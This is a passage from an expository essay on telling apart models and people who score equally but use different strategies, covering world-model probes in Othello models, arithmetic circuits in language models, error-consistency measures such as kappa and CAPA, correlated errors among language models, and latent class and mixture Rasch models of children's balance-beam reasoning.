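Othello is a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's. Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on two Othello models, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. Without interference, both produced valid games every time. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the synthetic model, which had more varied training data, again did better. It completed 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship model.

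Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a further test, the inductive-bias probe, which examines how a model learns something new. Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a row of five squares. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences. A model that organises its input by the walker's position should give these two sequences the same label. Over many random labellings, it should also distinguish between sequences that end on different squares.

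For Othello, the labels were assigned to boards. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped. When the researchers fine-tuned models to write out the whole board, the models often produced wrong boards that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones, so they seemed to group boards by their legal moves.

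Their other main example was astronomy. A transformer trained on simulated solar systems predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance. The researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They then searched for the formula that best fitted its force predictions, and five samples of solar systems produced five different, nonsensical formulas. One depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A formula search will fit something odd to any poor predictions, so these results are good evidence that the model had no single law to apply, but much weaker evidence that it contained five.

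Researchers who examined the internals of an Othello model found more structure than the probe suggests. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on random legal games, picks legal moves more than 99% of the time. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that earlier teams could read the state of each square from the model's activations with over 99% accuracy, and could change its moves by editing those activations. One of its neurons follows a very local rule, whereas a person would state one rule that covers every line on the board. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

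Singh and colleagues fitted short decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about the board) to each neuron, and the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The researchers then silenced the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability almost vanished in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns, but the model usually has other ways to find the move. Like the heuristics and the helix used for addition, the many local rules and the record of the board appear to be parts of one mechanism.

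A model can thus represent the board well and still not use that representation when it learns a new task. Yang and Park's results suggest one reason, since fine-tuning often reshaped the existing representation in their models whether or not the task required it. A test that relies on fine-tuning therefore partly measures the effects of fine-tuning itself.

### Sums in digits and in words

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked whether a model's internals can be used to predict where its ability will stop. They tested 13 open language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

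To find the circuit for each format, they paired every problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped. They estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference between its own answers to the two versions, and counted the top 1% of neurons as the circuit. Because the method uses the model's own answers, it identifies the neurons involved even when those answers are wrong. The overlap between two circuits is the number of neurons they share divided by the number in at least one of them.

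| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons, whereas two random selections of the same size would share about 1%. With only 13 models, the correlations are imprecise, and the true Italian correlation could be as strong as the Spanish one. Greater general ability might also increase both overlap and accuracy, without one causing the other.

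Comparisons within a single model avoid that problem. For each word problem, de Varda and colleagues measured how strongly it engaged the digit circuit. Stronger engagement was associated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. When a problem hardly engaged the circuit, the answer was almost always wrong, but with strong engagement a right answer was more likely but far from certain, since the model could still fail for other reasons. Part of this asymmetry comes from the low scores, because predicting failure on every Italian problem would be right more than 90% of the time for most models.

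If a model had a separate mechanism for sums written in words, it should sometimes get them right without the digit circuit, but that seldom happened. These models' ability to add therefore seems to depend largely on one set of neurons that only some number formats activate.

De Varda and colleagues caution that sharing neurons is not the same as sharing an algorithm. Their intervention supports the more limited claim that the digit circuit matters for getting a problem right. They copied the circuit's activity from a problem into the run on its swapped version and measured how far this restored the original preference. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, it tended to restore more on problems the model got right. A simpler signal, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, predicted correctness as well or better. In Llama 3.1 8B, this spread accounted for 11.9% of the variation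 in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for the circuit.

### Which differences reach behaviour

An internal difference between models does not affect scores on a task whose answers do not depend on it. The random-walk taxi model represents intersections similarly when they have the same legal turns. If it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can often recover its true position from its record of the previous few turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that most of its mistakes were harmless for this reason.

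Grouping Othello boards by their legal moves is just as harmless when the task is to name a legal move. It causes errors when the model must report which colour has more discs, because two boards can allow the same moves but have different disc counts. Vafa and colleagues retrained their 2025 models on this question and two similar ones, and the models that had done better on the inductive-bias probe also did better on these questions.

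Adding more test items may not expose such differences. The ordinary test for the BERT copies had 9,815 items and barely separated them. HANS separated them because its designers started from three shortcuts and wrote sentences on which each would fail. A guess about the mechanism can therefore help in choosing a test, even before anyone has confirmed the guess by looking inside the model. When every likely mechanism gives the same wrong answer, as the BERT copies did on passives, knowing which one a model uses does not help predict its answer.

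The training method can also affect whether a difference between models shows up on familiar questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, most of Yang and Park's models performed similarly on these questions. When the researchers limited how fast the internal representation could change during fine-tuning, accuracy on the same kind of question ranged from 10% to 86%, and the models that did well also tended to generalise to the mixed regions.

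## Image and language tasks: what shared errors reveal about strategy

When two models score equally on a test, researchers can also check whether they miss the same items. This requires neither new inputs nor access to the models' internals. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced the standard measure, error consistency, to test whether image classifiers recognise objects the way people do. Others have since extended it to language models. The difficult step is inferring a shared mechanism from shared errors.

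### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ take the same test. They agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, the share of items on which they agreed would be

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. Error consistency compares this with the agreement that researchers actually observe, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

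kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means the two systems miss exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a negative kappa means they overlap less than chance predicts.

If two classifiers are each right on 80 of 100 pictures, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 90 pictures, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69.

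Kappa is also a rescaled covariance. In this example both classifiers are right on 75 pictures and both are wrong on 15. On each of the other ten, only one of them is right. If 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the covariance of the two records is 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11, the share of pictures that both get right beyond what chance predicts. The excess of pictures that both get wrong is the same size, 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. Adding the two gives the excess agreement, so

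kappa = 2 × covariance / (1 − expected agreement),

which is again 0.22 / 0.32. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, derive this form and conclude that kappa measures whether two systems find the same items difficult. Accuracy determines how many errors a system makes, and the covariance depends on where they fall.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa equals the rate at which one would have to copy the other's results to produce the observed agreement. In the example, the second classifier would copy the first on 69% of the pictures. On the rest, it would be right at random 80% of the time.

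### People and networks looking at the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with convolutional neural networks, image classifiers that apply the same small filters across a whole picture. They tested 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops. The designers of CORnet-S had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects.

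The human data came from earlier experiments. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. The researchers therefore concentrated on three kinds of altered picture, each with ten human observers:

- **Cue-conflict pictures** (1,280) combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape counts as the right answer.
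- **Line drawings** (160) show only the edges of an object.
- **Silhouettes** (160) show only a black outline filled in.

On cue-conflict pictures, the average values of kappa included these:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (a network from 2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

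On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks agreed with each other even more than people did. The highest agreement, 0.793, was between two networks with different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. CORnet-S made almost the same errors as ResNet-50 despite its brain-inspired feedback. Networks that did better on ImageNet made errors more like people's on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict pictures or line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies, while the networks all seem to use fairly similar ones.

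### Unequal accuracy and small samples

Two systems with very different accuracies cannot have a high kappa, whatever their strategies. On cue-conflict pictures, people averaged about 78% correct and the 16 networks about 18%. Two systems with those accuracies must disagree on at least 60% of the pictures, which limits kappa to about 0.12. ResNet-50's 0.068 is therefore more than half of the maximum. For line drawings, with averages of 87% and 23%, the limit is below 0.1, so a kappa near zero is almost unavoidable. Only silhouettes, with averages of 75% and 45%, allowed a much higher kappa, up to just above 0.4. People and networks also differed least on silhouettes.

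Klein and colleagues make the same general criticism. People have similar accuracies, so comparing two people should give a higher kappa from the start than comparing a person with a network. One remedy is to choose pictures that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the copying rate even if the network's accuracy is different.

The same problem affects one of the more encouraging results from 2020. A network trained to rely on shape had a kappa of 0.195 with people, almost three times ResNet-50's. But the correct answer on cue-conflict pictures is the shape, so this training should also raise accuracy, which raises the highest kappa the network could reach. The result may still reflect a more human strategy, but that cannot be distinguished from the gain in accuracy using kappa.

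Kappa is also imprecise when there are few items. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, which is roughly the difference between people and machines in a larger 2021 experiment with 52 networks and 17 kinds of distortion. When they re-analysed that experiment, every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The main conclusion, that people are more consistent with each other than with the networks, still held. But in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour, any of the top ten could have been the second most consistent with people. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items per system and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%.

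### Silhouettes and newer models

In August 2026, Athreya and Malladi published a comparison in which most accuracies were much closer. They studied Gestalt grouping, the way human vision organises separate marks into wholes, in 45 models. One of their four tasks reused the silhouettes and the ten observers' answers. Fifteen of the models were image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Athreya and Malladi kept 80 silhouettes for the test and used other pictures to fit a simple classifier on top of each encoder. The other 30 models, which included commercial chatbots, answered in words.

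On these 80 pictures, people were right 71.9% of the time, and the average kappa between two people was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of them reached that kappa: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). Kappa differed widely even among models with almost equal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, were right on 77.5% and 77.0% of the pictures, but their kappas were 0.589 and 0.333. Claude Opus 4.7 was more accurate than both, at 81.2%, but had a kappa of 0.329.

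Here too, therefore, equal scores came with different patterns of error. The results also differ from the near-zero kappas found in 2020. With its added classifier, ResNet-50 was right on 73.8% of the silhouettes and had a kappa of 0.315, nearly two-thirds of the human value. The near-zero values in the older study were probably due in large part to the accuracy gap, although most of them came from harder kinds of picture.

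Eighty pictures are far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The human benchmark is an average of values that range from 0.150 to 0.812 across pairs of people. A model that resembled people on one task did not reliably do so on another. The rank correlations of the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.62 between tasks. Athreya and Malladi treat agreement with people as evidence about behaviour, and say it does not imply human-like internal mechanisms.

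### Different wrong answers in language models

Tests for language models often have four or more options per question. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different options. It also ignores how confident the models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with both problems in a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same form as kappa, but with new definitions of agreement:

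observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over options, of P₁(option) × P₂(option)

expected agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, q₁ and q₂ are their average probabilities for the right answer, and n is the number of options. The factor 1/(n − 1) comes from assuming that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the same as error consistency when there are two options and no information about confidence.

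Suppose the two classifiers from the first example are language models that answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they choose the same wrong option on all 15 questions that both get wrong, CAPA is 0.71. If they choose the same one on only five of the 15, as expected from random choice, CAPA is 0.42. Error consistency is 0.69 in both cases.

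The probabilities matter when a model is unsure. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the models choose different answers although their probabilities are almost identical. CAPA records an agreement of 0.50 on that question instead of 0. Comparing an unsure model with itself also gives an agreement of only about 0.50, since 0.51² + 0.49² is about 0.50. CAPA can therefore rise because models become more confident.

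Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and two large sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend also appeared when they ignored the models' probabilities, so growing confidence does not explain it. It resembles the convergence that Huh and colleagues described, but in answers rather than representations.

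Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They took existing answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

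On the HuggingFace leaderboard, a shared architecture added 7.6 percentage points to models' agreement on their errors, and a shared developer added 6.6. More accurate models agreed more even after the researchers accounted for these factors.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Agreement this close suggests that they share an origin, such as one being a modified copy of the other. In that case they would be two copies of one realizer, like a vision model from Meta and its parent language model, which gave the same answer on 97% of their shared errors.

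### Shared errors in 2026

Studies from 2026 found strongly correlated errors on several other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

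*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. With an average correlation r, k models carry as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item on average.

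With numerical estimates, researchers can measure how large each error is as well as whether an answer is wrong. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Each model answered each question about 350 times. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 is off by one. Errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between two answers from different models.

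All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. They also shared other errors, since different models' errors still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers averaged each model's answers to a question and removed this common trend. Averaging removes most of the random variation, so correlations below 1 suggest that the models also have systematic errors of their own.

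Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked for shared errors inside the models. They asked 15 open models whether claims were true and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each claim's truth from a model's internal activity. If each model represented the facts correctly and went wrong only when producing its answer, errors should be much less correlated across models for the probes than for the outputs. But the correlations were 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the outputs.

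This makes it less likely that the models share errors only in the final step. It does not show that they process claims in the same way, because a probe detects what information is present, not how the model computed it. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled claims, which may have caused some of the shared errors. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, so most of the correlation remained when the developer changed.

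### The same errors from different mechanisms

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that similar errors are "a necessary, but not a sufficient condition for similar strategies". To show why they are not sufficient, they gave the example of two methods for sorting a list. Quicksort divides the list around a chosen element and sorts each part in the same way, while mergesort sorts two halves separately and merges them. Both always return the same list, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. Similarly, the high kappa between image networks is not enough to show that they use similar strategies, although the researchers leaned towards that conclusion.

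If someone disabled carrying in the carry program and deleted from the lookup table every answer that program then got wrong, the two adding programs would fail on the same problems and have a kappa of 1. Their wrong responses would still differ. For 47 + 38, the damaged carry program would answer 75, while the table would return nothing. A measure like CAPA, which compares the wrong answers themselves, would tell the programs apart unless someone also stored the carry program's wrong answers in the table.

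Common training data can also lead language models to make similar mistakes, though nobody builds them to do so. Goel and colleagues found that the similarity of errors rose faster with accuracy among models that had undergone instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. This may be because developers use similar data for it. After this tuning, CAPA with Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for a Falcon3 transformer and from 0.02 to 0.07 for a Falcon3 model with the Mamba architecture. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture matters less than training, but they compared only a few models, and the gap between 0.17 and 0.07 would also be expected if architecture mattered.

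Difficult items are another common cause of shared errors. If a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, systems with little in common may all choose it. Kappa corrects for each system's overall accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between items. Goel and colleagues tested this by grouping questions according to how many models got them right. Similarity rose only slightly for the hardest questions, so difficulty does not appear to explain why better models make more similar mistakes. It could still account for part of the similarity at every level of difficulty, because equally hard questions may differ in how tempting their wrong answers are.

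*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the reasoning that language models write in English and in another language when both versions end in the same answer. Dissimilar reasoning was a sign of a hard question, and shared wrong answers were concentrated on such questions, so a matching mistake often came with less similar reasoning. What a model writes is weak evidence of its mechanism, as Claude's account of its own addition showed, but if shared mistakes usually came from shared reasoning, we would expect the opposite result.

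Models sometimes appear to share an error because the answer key is faulty. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. On seven of them, at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. The models agreed on those six because they were right, and any sound method could have led them to the same answer. Such questions are too rare to account for most shared errors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič checked their answer key, they flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, and removing these changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. They list shared knowledge from similar text, properties of the questions and faulty answers as possible causes, and note that the correlations cannot identify which one is responsible.

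Models can also share a preference for certain answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the task was to label the relation between two texts. The label "contradiction" was correct for only 16.5% of the items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine models missed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined which questions a model tends to get right or wrong together. If several questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model should get all of them right or all of them wrong. Across 24 models, the strongest such pattern, apart from general skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the content. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounted for most of this pattern, and Ali found barely detectable structure after controlling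 for letters. Such preferences are part of how a model produces its answers, but they may reveal little about how it solves the problem.

### Different errors from the same mechanism

Similar errors are also not always necessary for similar strategies. For example, two copies of the carry program could run on unreliable machines that each garble the final answer on a random fifth of the sums. Both copies would use the same algorithm and score 80%, but their errors would be independent, so the expected kappa would be 0.

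Language models have this kind of randomness because they usually sample each token from a probability distribution. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data in which GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, its most common answer to a question made up 46% of its answers on average. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, the figure was 89%. Two runs of the same model can therefore disagree often on one test and rarely on another. Researchers need to know how often each model agrees with itself across runs before concluding that two models use different strategies. The kappa between two people can't replace this measurement, because it reflects both differences between people and variation within each person.

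Even without randomness, two networks that run the same algorithm can make errors on different items if their settings differ. Disc networks for modular addition, for example, average points on a circle. One that keeps only the circle with frequency 1 does worst on pairs of numbers that differ by about 29, while one that keeps only the circle with frequency 2 does worst on pairs that differ by about 15 or 44.

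Kappa is also less informative when systems are almost always right. If both are perfect, expected agreement is 1 and calculating kappa requires dividing by zero. If only one is perfect, kappa is always 0. The intact carry program and the version that has lost its carries therefore have a kappa of 0, even though they share every step except one. Scores of 98% or 99% cause a similar problem because kappa then depends on a handful of items. On a 1,000-item test, two systems with 99% accuracy make ten errors each. Kappa is about 0.49 if they share five of those errors and about 0.39 if they share four.

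Shared errors are therefore necessary for a shared algorithm only if the two systems also have similar settings, similar accuracy and little randomness, and the test is hard enough to produce errors in both. Under those conditions, a kappa near zero is good evidence against a shared strategy. If a model's kappa with people is well below its kappa with itself, the model and people differ systematically, but the difference may lie in the settings or input processing rather than the algorithm.

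A high kappa is more informative if the test items distinguish between particular strategies. On ordinary sentence pairs, a high kappa between two copies of BERT could just mean that both find long sentences hard. On the HANS sentences, the same kappa would be better evidence that both copies rely on matching words. Psychologists who study children's reasoning use such items to infer latent classes, which are groups of test-takers whose patterns of answers fit the same rule.

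## Children's strategies on balance-beam problems and the test models built for them

Developmental psychologists had to deal with equal scores from different methods long before anyone tested language models. Their best-studied case is the balance-beam task. A beam rests on a central support, with evenly spaced pegs on both sides. The experimenter puts some identical weights on one peg on each side and asks a child which side will go down, or whether the beam will stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product goes down.

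The psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules, which Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, describe as follows:

- Rule I compares the number of weights and ignores distance.
- Rule II does the same, but compares distances if the numbers of weights are equal.
- Rule III always considers both, and guesses if one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance.
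- Rule IV compares the products.

Later researchers also proposed an addition rule. When weight and distance conflict, a child who follows this rule adds them on each side instead of multiplying them.

Suppose there are three weights on the second peg on the left and one weight on the fifth peg on the right. Multiplying weight by distance gives 6 and 5, so the left side goes down. Children who use Rule I or II get this right because the left side has more weights. Children who have learned to consider distance even when the weights differ do worse on this item. Those who use Rule III have to guess, and are right one time in three. Those who use the addition rule add weight and distance, compare 5 with 6, and are always wrong.

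The expected percentages of correct answers are below. The conflict types are named after what decides the outcome, and the addition rule cannot solve any of the conflict items here.

| Item type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition rule | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (both sides identical) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight (only the weights differ) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
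| Distance (only the distances differ) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Conflict, more distant side falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Conflict, beam stays level | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 50 | 67 | 67 | 50 | 100 |

On a test with equal numbers of all six types, Rules II and III therefore have the same expected score, and so do Rule I and the addition rule. If addition could solve all the conflict items, the addition rule would score 100% and tie with Rule IV instead. Near-ties also occur in real data. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* (2020) sorted children into five groups by their patterns of answers, and two groups averaged 60.5% and 61.9%.

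### From matching rules to latent classes

Siegler worked out the answers each rule predicts and assigned each child to the rule that best matched the child's answers, allowing for a few mismatches. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, objected that the cut-off for a match was arbitrary. Siegler's method also cannot find a rule the researcher has not thought of.

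They used latent class analysis instead. It assumes that the children belong to a small number of unobserved classes, and that all children in a class have the same probability of giving each answer to an item. The probability of a whole set of answers is then

P(answers) = sum over classes of [share of children in the class × product over items of P(answer to the item, given the class)].

A computer program estimates the shares and probabilities from the answers alone. Researchers repeat this with different numbers of classes, choose the number that fits best after a penalty for complexity, and then check whether the classes look like rules.

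A child's pattern of answers can be strong evidence of class membership even when the total score is not. Suppose a child correctly answers all five conflict items in which the heavier side falls. A child using Rule II would always do this, apart from slips, but a child using Rule III would do it with a probability of only (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243.

Jansen and van der Maas analysed the answers of 484 pupils in Grades 7 and 8. They found groups of pupils whose answers appeared to follow rules, though some of these rules differed from Siegler's. No group had mastered the correct rule, and the rules used in the transitional period were hard to identify.

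They also applied the method to a neural network, a 1989 simulation by the psychologist James McClelland. It had been offered as a model of how children come to use rules for such tasks, and was supposed to acquire those rules in sudden jumps, as children seem to. The latent class models did not fit the network's answers, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not describe its behaviour.

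Hofman and colleagues later compared two large sets of answers from children. The best model for the 779 children who took a paper test had nine classes. Six matched recognisable rules, including Rules I, II and IV and the addition rule, and the other three followed no clear rule. Children in the Rule I class clearly belonged there, with an average membership probability of 0.95. The averages for the other five rule classes were between 0.65 and 0.77.

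The second set came from an online game with a 20-second time limit, immediate feedback and rewards. The best model for this set had four classes, none of which resembled Rule I, II or IV. Children were more often right when the two products were far apart, whereas a child who follows a rule should do equally well on all items of one type. The online children were younger, which might explain why no class used Rule IV, but not why none used Rule I, the simplest rule. Practice is a more likely reason, since most had played the game before and had solved about 800 problems on average.

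Some psychologists think that children do not follow separate rules at all, but combine weight and distance in one calculation. Hofman and colleagues expressed this idea as

s = α × (difference in weights) + (1 − α) × (difference in distances),

where each difference is left minus right. The child predicts that the left side will fall if s is above a threshold C, that the right side will fall if s is below −C, and otherwise that the beam will stay level. With a threshold of 0.05, setting α to 1 reproduces Rule I, 0.9 reproduces Rule II on ordinary items, and 0.5 reproduces the addition rule. Three of the rules can therefore be described as one algorithm with different settings. Rule IV cannot, because it needs multiplication.

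If children differed only by degree, their values of α should form a single hump. They did not on the paper test, where α was 1 for 36% of the children, 0 for 2.4%, and spread around 0.5 for most of the others. Online, α was 1 for only about 4%. Hofman and colleagues concluded that both groups showed some differences in kind, but that the online children differed more by degree.

Researchers have also disputed the statistical method. Shultz and Takane argued in 2007 that Siegler's matching method had advantages over latent class analysis. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen replied in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* that the matching method is similar to a very restricted latent class model, and that the shortcomings of latent class analysis were less severe than its critics suggested.

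### Averaging over strategies

Latent class models assign each child one strategy, but children may change strategy from one problem to the next. Siegler found this in first and second graders adding small numbers. Most psychologists believed that children of this age count up from the larger number, thinking "6, 7, 8, 9" for 3 + 6. This is called the "min" model because the number of steps equals the smaller number. It predicts that solution times increase linearly with the smaller number, and many studies had confirmed this prediction.

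In 1987 Siegler measured how long children took to solve each problem and asked them how they had solved it. He reports in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that the average times fitted the min model, as usual, but the children said they had used the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies in all, and most children used at least three.

The solution times supported the children's reports. The min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times on trials where children reported counting up from the larger number, but never as much as 40% on trials where they reported any other strategy.

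An average can mislead in this way if, for example, a child counts up on 36% of trials and takes two seconds on all the others, whatever the numbers. The average time still rises in a straight line with the smaller number, but less steeply than if the child always counted up. Researchers who find circuits in language models by averaging over many prompts run a similar risk, because the circuit that GPT-2 uses to choose a name depends on which person the sentence mentions first.

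The children's reports were not always reliable. In a later study of four- and five-year-olds by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. A child's description of a method needs to be checked against other evidence, as does Claude's account of carrying the 1.

### The Rasch model and its mixture version

Latent class analysis has another limitation: it assumes that everyone in a class is equally good at using the strategy. The Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing, makes almost the opposite assumption. People differ in ability, but the difficulty of each item is the same for everyone. The probability that a person with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly is

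P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

If a child's ability equals an item's difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 0.5. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Everyone who takes the same test and gets the same number of items right receives the same ability estimate, regardless of which items those were. The estimate therefore cannot distinguish between a child who uses Rule II and a child with the same score who uses Rule III.

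Rost (1990), in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes*, combined the two approaches in the mixture Rasch model. A Rasch model holds within each class, but each class has its own item difficulties, so ability is defined within a class.

Take two classes of equal size in which everyone has an ability of 0. In class A, item 1 has a difficulty of −1 and item 2 a difficulty of +1. In class B the difficulties are reversed. The probabilities of a correct answer are:

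| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Expected number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Class B | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Even mix of A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A single Rasch model fitted to the mix would give both items the same difficulty, although nobody in either class finds them equally hard.

The evidence for two classes comes from the combinations of answers. In the mix, 61% of people get exactly one item right, whereas a single Rasch model with equal difficulties predicts at most 50%, and less if people differ in ability. Someone who gets only item 1 right has a 0.88 probability of being in class A. Someone who gets both right, or neither, is equally likely to be in either class. On a long test of such items, the expected kappa would be about 0.21 for two people in the same class and −0.21 for two people in different classes.

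Rost tested the method on simulated answers to ten items from 1,800 people, split into two equal groups with opposite orders of item difficulty. Between 879 and 922 people got each item right, so a single Rasch model gave all ten items almost the same difficulty. The mixture model, starting from random values, recovered both sets of difficulties. It left 9% of the people unclassified because they had solved all the items or none.

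The same procedure split 869 adults who took a ten-item physics test into two plausible classes. One class did relatively well on theoretical items, such as knowing that a perpetual-motion machine would not work, and the other on practical items, such as drawing a circuit for two lamps. An ordinary latent class analysis needed four classes to show this difference, because its first three classes separated low, medium and high scorers. But the four-class analysis fitted the data better than the two-class mixture Rasch model, which Rost took as a sign that the Rasch model did not really hold for this test even within the classes.

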